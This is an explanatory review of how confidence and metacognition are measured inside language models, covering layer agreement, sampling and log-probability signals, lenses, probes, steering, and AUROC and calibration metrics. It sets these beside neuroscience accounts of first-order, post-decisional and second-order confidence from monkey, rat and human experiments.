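# Internal agreement signals and metacognition in language models

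## What confidence means and how a language model's internals are read

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Researchers look for signals that distinguish the two without needing to know the correct answer. Several of these signals measure agreement, such as whether the network's successive layers favor the same answer or whether its output probabilities concentrate on one option. Neuroscientists have recorded comparable signals in animals, whose neurons carry information about how likely a choice is to be right. This resemblance raises the questions of whether agreement inside a language model works like the confidence signals in brains, and whether a model that carries such a signal is assessing itself.

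### Five signals from one wrong answer

*Inside-Out* (2025), a study of facts that models encode but fail to express, includes the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses. The model was extremely unlikely to generate a correct answer, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 sampled responses. When asked to judge candidate answers, the model gave the same score to "Volvo Buses" and the wrong answer "BMW Group", which makes an engine also called the B58. But a score taken from the model's internal state ranked the candidates correctly.

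Suppose that the model answers "BMW Group". At least five measurements could warn a user of the error.

| Signal | How a researcher obtains it | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Layer agreement | Decode an answer from each intermediate layer and take the share that match "BMW Group" | internal consistency |
| Output consistency | Compare the model's probabilities for all the possible answers and see how far they gather on one | consistency |
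| Sample agreement | Put the question many times with random sampling and count how often the answers coincide | self-consistency, sampling-based consistency |
| Log-probability confidence | Take the probabilities that the model gave to the words of "BMW Group" as it wrote them | token confidence |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model how sure it is | verbal or verbalized confidence |

The word "consistency" causes most of the confusion because papers use it in different senses. In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) use it for a comparison across the layers of one network during a single run. They build on "self-consistency", a method that samples many chains of reasoning and pools their answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), consistency is how concentrated the model's beliefs over the answer options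 are, which depends only on the final distribution and not on whether the favoured option is right. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) measure "sampling consistency" by drawing 20 answers to each question and computing the share that match the correct one. This measures how reliably a model retrieves a fact, but it requires an answer key, so it can't warn users of errors in ordinary use.

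Output consistency and sample agreement are nearly the same when the answer is a single word. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, two independent samples match with probability 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.42, and repeated sampling only estimates what can be calculated directly from the distribution. The two measures can differ when the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. One chain of reasoning may end with nearly all the probability on "BMW Group" and another with nearly all on "Volvo Buses". Each run then has high output consistency, but sample agreement across runs is low.

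Log-probability confidence looks only at the answer the model gave. Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for an answer of *n* tokens Kumaran and colleagues average the logarithms of the token probabilities:

$$\text{average log-probability} = \frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave the first token of the answer, *p*<sub>2</sub> the probability it gave the second, and so on, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Averaging keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. A two-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has an overall probability of 0.36, but the average corresponds to 0.60 per token.

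On multiple-choice tests, confidence also depends on whether the probabilities are normalised over the answer letters, a choice that *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) makes explicit. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 0.30, the other letters 0.20 in total, and everything else (spaces, punctuation, the opening words of an explanation) the remaining 0.50. The raw confidence in A is 0.30, but normalised over the letters it is 0.60. Both figures use only the first token, so neither covers the answer that a reasoning model writes at the end of a long passage. Neither figure determines output consistency either. If one option has a probability of 0.6, the remaining 0.4 may all go to one other option or be split among three as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy, a standard measure of spread, is 0.97 bits in the first case and 1.57 in the second.

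Stated confidence needs no access to probabilities, which largely explains its popularity. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports that most deployed models do not expose token probabilities. Interfaces that do expose scores often give them only for the top 20 tokens, according to *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026). The main prompt in the first paper offers ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. The judging step in the Volvo example, known as P(True), combines the two approaches by asking the model to assess a proposed answer and then reading the probability of the word "True".

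Researchers have not settled which of these signals is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes three comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated scores were better calibrated than sampled probabilities. In 2024, Ni and colleagues found that token confidence did better on less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among samples beat stated confidence. The paper itself finds that the best signal can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

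### Confidence and metacognition

Kumaran and colleagues define confidence as a model's estimate of whether its answer is correct. By that definition, none of the five signals automatically counts as confidence. Layer agreement, for instance, is a count that a researcher makes from outside the model, and it could be high because a common misconception appears at every layer. Whether it counts as confidence depends on how well it correlates with correctness and whether the model uses it.

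*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes metacognition as a loop of monitoring, such as judging how well a task is going, and control, such as changing strategy because of that judgement. The survey finds no agreed definition for language models. Some papers apply the word to any revision of an output after reflection, and others to a judgement of competence that draws on internal representations. Here, metacognition means that a system monitors its own processing and then uses the result. A signal that only an outside observer reads is not metacognition, though it could be an input to it. Neuroscientists also distinguish first-order models of confidence, in which one signal determines both the decision and the confidence in it, from second-order models, in which a partly separate signal evaluates the decision.

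### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals are open to researchers, has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376 numbers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, layer ℓ does this:

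$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions. The MLP part is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately, starting from *h′*, the vector after attention has added to it. Because every layer only adds, the vector at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the output step multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

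Attention lets the computation at each position draw on that position and earlier ones, but not later ones. The first token after a finished answer, often a newline, can therefore hold a summary of the question and the answer, but it cannot reflect a later instruction. If a researcher places a request for a confidence rating after that newline and still finds information about confidence at the newline, the model computed that information without access to the request. Much of Kumaran and colleagues' argument about stated confidence depends on this rule.

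### Decoding what a layer contains

Since all layers write to the same residual stream, a researcher can apply the output step early. The logit lens, which a writer under the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, does exactly this:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the matrix of the output step. The formula leaves out anything the remaining layers would add, and the token with the highest score is the layer's latent prediction. On GPT-2, these predictions converge fairly steadily on the final answer. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found the method unreliable on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token itself. They also found that the method was biased toward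 certain tokens. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average distribution over the vocabulary diverged from the model's real output by 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model.

This bias affects layer agreement. On a true-or-false reasoning task, Xie and colleagues found that the penultimate layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" more than 90% of the probability whatever the question was. Without correction, whether such a layer agrees with the final answer depends only on whether that answer is "True" or "False", so its agreement carries no information about confidence. They therefore rebalanced each layer's predictions across the possible answers before counting agreement.

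The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues attacks the problem by learning a correction for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix *A* translates from the format of layer ℓ into the format that the output step uses, and the vector *b* can stand in for what the remaining layers add on average. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's distribution as close as possible to the model's own final distribution. It doesn't use correct answers, so it does little to teach the lens facts that the model lacks. The trained lens is much less biased than the logit lens and predicts text far better. But because the training target is the final output, the lens may miss intermediate steps of the computation, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that it misses them more than the logit lens does. This is a concern when counting agreeing layers,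 because they may appear to agree partly because the lens has learned to imitate the final answer.

A probe is a small classifier or regression that takes a vector from inside the model and predicts some property, such as whether the answer is correct. A linear probe has the form ŷ = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* come from training on labelled examples and *g* converts the result into a probability or a number. Because the labels come from outside the model, a probe is more flexible than a lens but also easier to misread. It may succeed by picking up something that merely accompanies the property, such as the topic of the question. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much of its accuracy remains. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is available. As Fedzechkina and colleagues point out, probing leaves open whether the model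 uses that information. The same limit applies to both lenses.

### Changing what a layer contains

Researchers test whether information inside a model affects its behaviour by altering that information and observing what the model does. In steering, they add a vector *v* to the residual stream during a run, changing the activation *h* to *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. A common choice for *v* is the average difference between two sets of activations, such as those from high-confidence and low-confidence answers. If the model's stated confidence rises when they add *v* and falls when they subtract it, then *v* influences stated confidence. Steering can disturb several features at once, so this result does not show how the influence works.

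Activation patching usually compares a run on an intact prompt with a run in which the researcher has destroyed part of the prompt, for instance by replacing the answer tokens with averages. The researcher then copies a single vector from the intact run into the damaged one. If the lost behaviour returns, that vector contained enough information to restore it.

Ablation tests whether a behaviour depends on a particular vector. The researcher replaces the vector with an average over many examples, which removes the information specific to that case, and checks whether the behaviour suffers. If it does, the behaviour depended on that vector. A null result is weaker evidence, because another position may hold a copy of the same information. The average is also not a neutral middle state. Kumaran and colleagues compare it to averaging the vectors for "brilliant" and "terrible", which does not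 yield "mediocre".

Decoding and intervention can give different results at the same position. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, a probe could decode confidence from the token just after the post-answer newline, but steering and patching at that token had no effect.

### Scoring a signal

A confidence signal can be good in two separate ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, and its values can match the real rate of success. AUROC measures the ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the match. The usual procedure sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each bin, and averages the gaps:

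$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

where *n*<sub>b</sub> of the *N* answers fall in bin *b*. Zero is perfect.

A signal that gives 0.95 to each of five right answers and 0.85 to each of five wrong ones has an AUROC of 1, because all 25 right-wrong pairs are in the correct order. It is still badly calibrated, since the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.85 in the lower bin, which gives an ECE of 0.45. A user who trusted the "85% sure" answers would be wrong every time, although a cut-off at 0.9 would separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. A signal that gives 0.5 to all ten answers has an ECE of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to check.

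Ranking and calibration can also diverge in real signals, though less dramatically. For Gemma 3 27B on 7,227 trivia questions, Kumaran and colleagues report that log-probability confidence ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence (AUROC 0.76 versus 0.74) but was worse calibrated (ECE 0.20 versus 0.13). Poor calibration is easier to repair with labelled examples than poor ranking, because any rescaling that preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged. A signal's AUROC for predicting whether an answer is right can also differ widely from its AUROC for predicting whether the model will later keep that answer.

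When a model gives a yes-or-no verdict on its own answer, researchers often use d-prime (*d′*), a measure from signal detection theory. It compares how often the model approves right answers (the hit rate, *H*) with how often it approves wrong ones (the false-alarm rate, *F*):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A *d′* of zero means that the verdicts do not discriminate at all. In the trivia experiment, Gemma approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Those rates convert to about 2.05 and 0.47, a difference of roughly 1.6, close to the 1.67 that Kumaran and colleagues report. Approving two-thirds of its errors makes Gemma look like a worse judge than it is, because much of that rate comes from a general tendency to approve answers. *d′* separates this tendency from the ability to tell right from wrong.

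Psychologists have a companion measure, meta-*d′*, for graded confidence ratings. Liu and colleagues explain that dividing meta-*d′* by *d′* for the underlying task gives a measure of self-monitoring that accounts for how good the subject is at the task.

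## First-order and second-order models of confidence in neuroscience

Neuroscientists mostly study confidence through choices much simpler than a trivia question. For example, a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and decides whether they drift left or right, or a rat sniffs a mixture of two odours and decides which is stronger. The experimenter knows the right answer on every trial and controls how hard the trial is. Models of confidence in these tasks differ mainly in whether the signal that determines the choice also determines the confidence in it.

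### Confidence as distance from a criterion

The simplest account of confidence comes from signal detection theory. In the notation of *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making* (Fleming and Daw, 2017), the world is in one of two states, *d* = −1 (dots move left) or *d* = +1 (dots move right). The observer has access only to a noisy internal sample *X*, which comes from a normal distribution with mean *d* and standard deviation σ. The observer answers "right" if *X* is above a criterion of zero and "left" otherwise.

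The same sample also yields confidence. A value just above zero could easily have come from either state, while a value far above zero would rarely come from leftward motion. If both states are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule turns the distance from the criterion into a probability of being right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2|X|/\sigma^2}}$$

With σ = 1, a sample of 0.5 gives a confidence of 0.73 and a sample of 2 gives 0.98. The confidence is 0.5 at *X* = 0 and can't go lower, because the observer would have answered "left" if the evidence favoured "left". This is the first-order model, in which the sign of one variable determines the choice and its size determines the confidence.

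The formula also contains σ, so an observer who uses it needs an estimate of their own sensory noise. With σ = 2, the same sample of 0.5 gives a confidence of only 0.56. Some researchers reserve "second-order" or "metacognitive" for this step of estimating one's own noise. Constant, Salomon and colleagues (2022), in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, asked people how much control they felt over a virtual hand that copied their finger movements, sometimes with a delay and sometimes in dim light. A model with no estimate of sensory noise explained these ratings best, although it did not explain people's confidence. The rest of this discussion follows Fleming and Daw's terms, in which a first-order model can estimate σ, and a model is second-order if it has a separate variable for evaluating the choice.

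### Recordings from monkeys and rats

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) looked for a confidence signal in neurons already known to take part in decisions. Two rhesus monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds, waited through a delay and then reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. A correct answer earned a drink, and a wrong one led to a short time-out. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots had vanished. Looking at this "sure target" always earned a drink, about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. The monkeys could not predict whether the sure target would appear, so they had to decide on the direction every time.

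The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. Learning which displays were hard cannot fully explain their choices, because they were more accurate when they declined the sure target than when it was not offered, at almost every level of difficulty. The improvement held even when the experimenters replayed identical dot patterns, so the monkeys must have been responding to something that varied inside them from one trial to the next.

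Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex where firing builds up as evidence for a particular eye movement accumulates. Each neuron fired strongly before the monkey chose the target in that neuron's part of the visual field, and weakly before it chose the opposite one. On trials where the monkey later took the sure reward, firing had settled at an intermediate rate before the sure target appeared.

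Firing rates on those trials varied significantly less than they would have if the monkey had firmly decided "left" on some and firmly decided "right" on the rest, a mixture that could also produce an intermediate average. After the researchers subtracted the average response to each strength and direction of motion, the remaining fluctuations in firing still predicted whether the monkey would opt out, so the difficulty of the display did not explain the link.

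A simple model reproduced the behaviour. In the model, evidence accumulates over time until it reaches a bound or the dots disappear. The sign of the total determines the chosen direction, and the total together with the elapsed time determines the odds of being right. The monkey opts out if those odds fall below a threshold. Kiani and Shadlen fitted the model's three parameters to other trials and then predicted accuracy on the trials where the monkeys declined the sure reward, with an R² of 0.95. They argue that this mechanism can explain the wagers without metacognition, though they allow that an animal's awareness of certainty might draw on the same neurons.

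Similar evidence had come from rats a year earlier. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012), which reviews both experiments, describes how Kepecs and colleagues recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, while rats sorted odour mixtures. After the choice but before the rat learned the outcome, firing rates differed between right and wrong choices, even among trials of equal difficulty. The rat's recent history of rewards could not explain this difference, but a race model could. In this model, evidence for each option accumulates towards a bound, and confidence is the gap between the two totals at the moment of decision.

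These recordings did not show that the rats' behaviour depended on the orbitofrontal cortex. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, tested whether it did, using a task in which ten rats showed their confidence by how long they waited for a reward. After choosing a side, a rat had to keep its snout in the port for between half a second and eight seconds to get water, which came only if the choice was right. The experimenters withheld the water on 10 to 15% of correct trials so that they could measure how long the rat would wait when it was right as well as when it was wrong.

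How long should a rat wait? As the seconds pass without water, it becomes less likely that the choice was right, and at some point the rat would do better to start a new trial. Lak and colleagues derive the best moment to leave:

$$T = \tau \ln\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\cdot\frac{1-\kappa\tau}{\kappa\tau}\right)$$

Here *C* is the confidence, τ is the time constant of the reward delay (1.5 seconds in the experiment), and κ is the rate of reward the rat could expect elsewhere. If κτ is 0.1, for example, a rat with a confidence of 0.9 should wait about 6.6 seconds, and a rat with a confidence of 0.6 about 3.9 seconds. The model fitted the rats' behaviour well. They waited longer before leaving on trials where their choice was more likely to be right. When the researchers inactivated the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats' accuracy stayed the same, but their waiting times no longer reliably reflected their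 confidence.

This dissociation is strong evidence that the brain needs a particular region to express confidence but not to choose, and weaker evidence about how the brain computes confidence. In the equations of Lak and colleagues, *C* is still the distance of one internal sample from the criterion, so the orbitofrontal cortex might just read out a first-order variable and convert it into waiting. *Behavior and modality general representation of confidence* (Masset et al., 2020) found that single orbitofrontal neurons track confidence whether the rat decided by smell or by hearing, and that their activity predicts both how long the rat waits and how it updates its strategy on later trials. A monitoring system would need a general-purpose signal like this, but a general read-out of many first-order variables would look the same.

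### Evidence that arrives after the choice

Yeung and Summerfield raise one difficulty for the idea that confidence simply reflects the evidence at the moment of choice. If a decision occurs whenever the evidence reaches a fixed bound, the evidence is the same at every decision, so every choice should come with the same confidence. Kiani and Shadlen avoid this problem by making confidence depend on decision time as well. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) returned to the problem in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, recording from many parietal neurons at once while monkeys performed a task in which they could respond as soon as they were ready. Shortly before the response, the neurons favouring one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was right, which would be enough to produce the usual human patterns of confidence.

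The second difficulty is that people change their minds. In an experiment by Resulaj and colleagues that Yeung and Summerfield review, people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards one of two targets. The dots vanished as soon as the hand began to move, but people sometimes set off towards one target and then swerved to the other. These changes corrected mistakes more often than they spoiled right answers. Since people saw no new dots after they began to move, they must have used evidence that had reached the eye earlier but had not yet influenced their decision. Older work by Rabbitt is consistent with this explanation. People are good at noticing their own errors in fast, easy tasks, but worse when the stimulus is very brief, presumably because there is then less left to process after the response.

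A post-decisional model adds this late evidence to the first-order one. Fleming and Daw write *X*<sub>act</sub> for the variable that decides the action and *X*<sub>conf</sub> for the variable that determines confidence:

$$X_{\text{conf}} = X_{\text{act}} + X_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose that *X*<sub>act</sub> is 0.5, so the observer answers "right", and that *X*<sub>new</sub> then arrives as −1.5, which brings the total to −1. If both samples have unit noise, the total has mean 2*d* and variance 2, and the probability that "right" was correct falls to 0.12. The observer has detected a probable error without a separate monitor, because the single stream of evidence continued after the choice.

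### Fleming and Daw's second-order model

In their own model, Fleming and Daw propose that the brain evaluates its decisions much as one person would judge another's. They ask the reader to imagine an actor and a confidence-rater who watch the same dots. The rater sees which answer the actor gives but not the evidence inside the actor's head. To judge whether the actor is right, the rater has to combine her own view of the dots, the actor's answer, and her knowledge of how reliable she and the actor each are.

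Formally, both variables come from a joint normal distribution around the true state:

$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{\text{act}} \\ X_{\text{conf}} \end{bmatrix} \sim N(d, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} \sigma_{\text{act}}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} & \sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

The two σ terms give the noise in each variable, and ρ gives the correlation between them. The action *a* is +1 if *X*<sub>act</sub> is above zero and −1 otherwise. Confidence, which the paper calls *z*, is the probability that the action matches the state of the world:

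$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a, \Sigma)$$

*X*<sub>act</sub> doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The evaluating system has no access to it and has to infer what it might have been. Bayes' rule splits the calculation into two parts:

$$P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, a, \Sigma) \propto P(d \mid X_{\text{conf}}, \Sigma)\; P(a \mid X_{\text{conf}}, d, \Sigma)$$

The first factor is what *X*<sub>conf</sub> alone implies about the state of the world. The second is how likely the observed action would be if the world were in state *d*, averaged over all the values *X*<sub>act</sub> could have taken.

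In one example, both states are equally likely, both noise terms are 1, and ρ is 0.5. The system has chosen +1, but its confidence variable is −1.

1. On its own, *X*<sub>conf</sub> = −1 gives a probability of 0.12 that the true state is +1 and 0.88 that it is −1.
2. If the true state is +1, then *X*<sub>conf</sub> is two units too low. With a correlation of 0.5, *X*<sub>act</sub> is probably about one unit too low as well, so its expected value is 0. The chance that the system would choose +1 is then 0.50.
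3. If the true state is −1, then *X*<sub>conf</sub> is exactly where it should be, and the expected value of *X*<sub>act</sub> is −1. Its remaining standard deviation is √0.75, or 0.87, so the chance of choosing +1 is only 0.12.
4. Multiplying gives 0.12 × 0.50 = 0.060 for the state +1 and 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.109 for the state −1 (using unrounded figures). The confidence is 0.060 / (0.060 + 0.109), or about 0.35.

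A confidence of 0.35 means that, by the system's own estimate, its choice is more likely wrong than right, but this is still much higher than the 0.12 that *X*<sub>conf</sub> alone would support. The choice of +1 raised the estimate because it came from a decision system that is usually right and must have had some evidence for +1. A first-order system with *X*<sub>act</sub> = 0.5 would have made the same choice with a confidence of 0.73.

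The influence of the choice is even clearer when the confidence variable favors neither option. With *X*<sub>conf</sub> = 0 and the same settings, confidence is still about 0.72, based entirely on how reliable the system's choices are.

The model contains the simpler ones as special cases. If ρ is 1 and the two noise terms are equal, *X*<sub>conf</sub> and *X*<sub>act</sub> are identical and the model becomes first-order. If *X*<sub>conf</sub> contains all the information about the world that *X*<sub>act</sub> does, the model becomes post-decisional. In the earlier example with a total of −1, learning the action would have left the confidence at 0.12, since the total already included the evidence behind the action.

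Fleming and Daw suggest that regions at the front of the brain, such as the frontopolar cortex, might combine the evidence with knowledge of the action, but they do not specify the mechanism. The two variables might belong to parallel pathways, or to the same neurons at different times, or *X*<sub>conf</sub> might be a noisy copy of *X*<sub>act</sub> in another region. This generality makes the model useful as a framework but hard to refute, because almost any imperfect link between choosing and evaluating counts as second-order.

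### What the three models predict

Fleming and Daw compare the models on three findings from experiments.

| Model | Does it produce the X-pattern? | Can it detect errors? | Does the choice itself change confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Yes | No | No |
| Post-decisional | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second-order | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the X-pattern, confidence rises with stimulus strength on correct trials and falls with it on errors, so the two lines spread apart from a common starting point. A first-order system can produce this pattern without self-monitoring, so the pattern is not evidence that an animal knows a mistake on an easy trial is especially suspicious. Suppose the dots move left, the samples have unit noise, and confidence is a sample's distance from zero. With weak motion the mean might be −0.2, and the samples that wrongly land above zero lie 0.73 above it on average.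 With strong motion and a mean of −2, very few samples land above zero, and those that do lie only 0.37 above it on average. The average distance for correct samples rises from 0.88 to 2.06. Confidence falls on errors because, when motion is strong, the few samples that land on the wrong side usually land close to zero. The same pattern in a language model, with confidence in wrong answers falling as questions get easier, would therefore not show that the model monitors itself.

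Fleming and Daw define error detection as confidence below 0.5 in a two-way choice, which means that the system now prefers the option it rejected. A first-order system can't reach this state, so error detection shows that the evaluation uses something the choice did not. It doesn't single out the second-order model, because the post-decisional model can also reach this state, as the example with the late sample shows.

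Timing might help to distinguish the two. The brain's electrical activity shows a dip, called the error-related negativity, around the moment of a mistaken response. Fleming and Daw suggest that this detection may be too fast for evidence to keep accumulating in series, and that the brain may hold evidence against the choice in parallel. But they also cite a comparison by Maniscalco and Lau in which a model with a noisy copy of the decision evidence fitted people's ratings better than models with parallel streams.

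The second-order model also predicts, less obviously, that a monitor detects errors better when it follows the decision system less closely. In simulations with accuracy fixed at about 84%, the system detects most errors when *X*<sub>conf</sub> is precise and only weakly correlated with *X*<sub>act</sub>. As the correlation ρ approaches 1, the system detects none, because whatever misled the choice also misled the evaluation.

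The same separation allows an observer to be better at judging answers than at giving them. In first-order accounts, meta-*d′* (sensitivity in self-evaluation) can't exceed *d′* (sensitivity in the task). Fleming and Daw note that it often does in pooled data from several human experiments. Maniscalco and Lau, who devised the measure, have attributed such values to estimation error or to shifts in people's criteria. The second-order model produces them whenever *X*<sub>conf</sub> is less noisy than *X*<sub>act</sub>. The model can also explain overconfidence, because an observer with wrong beliefs about the noise or the correlation can get a biased result even from a perfect calculation.

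### Experiments on action and confidence

The effect of choice on confidence is the only feature that separates the second-order model from both rivals, so it matters when an experiment asks for confidence ratings. People can use their response as evidence only if they rate their confidence after responding. The second-order model therefore predicts that ratings given after the choice should distinguish better between right and wrong answers than ratings given before it, and should be lower on average. The worked example shows why they are lower. Before acting, a system with *X*<sub>conf</sub> = −1 would give the answer −1 a probability of 0.88. If it then finds that it has chosen +1, its confidence in that choice is 0.35.

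While revising their paper, Fleming and Daw found an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues that had already compared confidence ratings made before and after a decision. Participants judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram they had studied. Those who decided before rating their confidence were better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. Their confidence was also lower overall, but the difference was not statistically significant.

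People who rate their confidence later in a trial have more time to think. Wokke, Achoui and Cleeremans (2020), in *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making*, tried to remove this advantage by inserting a one-second blank after the stimulus in every condition. Participants decided whether most of the moving dots were red or green. A cue then told them which key meant which colour, so they could not prepare a movement earlier. They rated their confidence before the cue, between the cue and the key press, or after the key press.

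Accuracy was the same in all three conditions. Metacognitive efficiency, which measures how well people judge their answers relative to how well they do the task, was higher after the key press than before the cue. The intermediate condition did not differ significantly from either. A second experiment, with a fixed assignment of keys to colours, also found higher efficiency after the response than before it. Confidence was slightly lower after the response (2.63 against 2.70 on the rating scale). The effects were weak in each experiment, with 15 and 19 participants in the main comparisons. Wokke and colleagues found strong evidence only when they pooled the data, which gave a Bayes factor of 19, meaning that the data were 19 times more likely if acting first helps than if it does not. Scalp recordings showed closer synchrony between motor and frontal areas when people rated their confidence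 after responding, but not when they named a random letter instead.

Stimulating the brain gives a more direct test. In an earlier experiment that Fleming and Daw describe, Fleming and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. Pulses that conflicted with the participant's action lowered confidence on correct trials, and pulses that matched it raised confidence, while accuracy stayed the same. Information about the movement evidently affected how participants judged their decisions.

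None of this proves that there is a separate monitoring system. Fleming and Daw concede that a single accumulator would also show an effect of action if it leaked. Someone who has forgotten part of the evidence but remembers the choice should treat the choice as a clue to what the evidence was. Kvam and colleagues found that people's confidence was less extreme and more accurate after making a choice than after an arbitrary mouse click. They attributed this to the choice interfering with later accumulation. The dots stayed on the screen after the choice, so continued evidence is a serious alternative explanation.

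First-order accounts have also become better at explaining mismatches between confidence and accuracy. Khalvati, Kiani and Rao (2021), in *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence*, fitted a single Bayesian model to the behavior of monkeys in the sure-target task. The model accounted for the monkeys' choices, predicted their wagers, and reproduced discrepancies such as the hard-easy effect, in which observers are overconfident on hard problems and underconfident on easy ones. In this model, the mismatch comes from the observer's incomplete knowledge of the task, without a second stream of evidence.

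*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes another first-order example, an artificial neural network that learned to judge the orientation of images and could decline to answer for a small guaranteed reward. The network learned to represent its decisions and its confidence with a single variable, much like the parietal neurons in monkeys, although nobody designed it to do so. Training for reward was enough to produce confidence-guided behaviour without a separate monitor, and the same could be true of a language model that learns to decline questions.

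### Confidence as self-consistency

All three models treat confidence as an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Another tradition holds that people cannot estimate this, and that confidence instead reflects how reliably they would give the same answer again. The psychologist Asher Koriat developed this view in studies where people answered the same two-choice questions several times. They were more confident when they gave their usual answer than when they gave the other one. The strongest evidence came from questions that most people got wrong, where those who gave the wrong answer tended to be more confident than those who gave the right one.

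Caziot and Mamassian made a similar argument for perception in *Perceptual Confidence Judgments Reflect Self-Consistency* (2021). They biased what people saw in two experiments. In one, people adapted to a stimulus that distorted how they saw later ones. In the other, the researchers changed how often different stimuli appeared. People's confidence followed their biased perceptions. They could judge how reliable those perceptions were, but not how far the bias had shifted them from the truth.

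Signal detection theory shows why this should happen. Suppose a bias adds 2 to every sample an observer receives. When the dots move left, the samples centre on +1 instead of −1, and the observer answers "right" 84% of the time. These answers are all wrong, but they are as consistent as the correct answers an unbiased observer gives to rightward motion, and they come with the same confidence. Evidence from a second variable can expose the error only if the bias doesn't affect that variable too.

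The distinction may matter less in everyday conditions. *Task-optimized models of sensory uncertainty reproduce human confidence judgments* compared people's bets on a sound's location or pitch with the uncertainty of a computer model trained on the same tasks. The bets closely followed the model's uncertainty, which suggests that human confidence is appropriate when perception is reliable. Consistency is a good guide to accuracy when errors are mostly random, but not when they are systematic, as they are when a language model has learned a common misconception from its training text. Asked about the Volvo B58, a model may name the same wrong manufacturer in sample after sample. On the self-consistency account, it should then be highly confident.

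### Predictions for a language model

In a language model, the natural counterpart of *X*<sub>act</sub> is the set of scores from which the model picks its answer, which researchers can summarise as log-probability confidence. The counterpart of *X*<sub>conf</sub> is whatever the model uses when it later rates or checks the answer, perhaps a summary at the post-answer position. The models of confidence differ on how much each signal should help predict whether the answer is right once the other is known.

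| Account | Does the later signal add to log-probability confidence? | Does log-probability confidence add to the later signal? |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | No | No |
| First-order with a noisy read-out | No | Yes |
| Post-decisional | Yes | No |
| Second-order with partly separate evidence | Yes | Yes |

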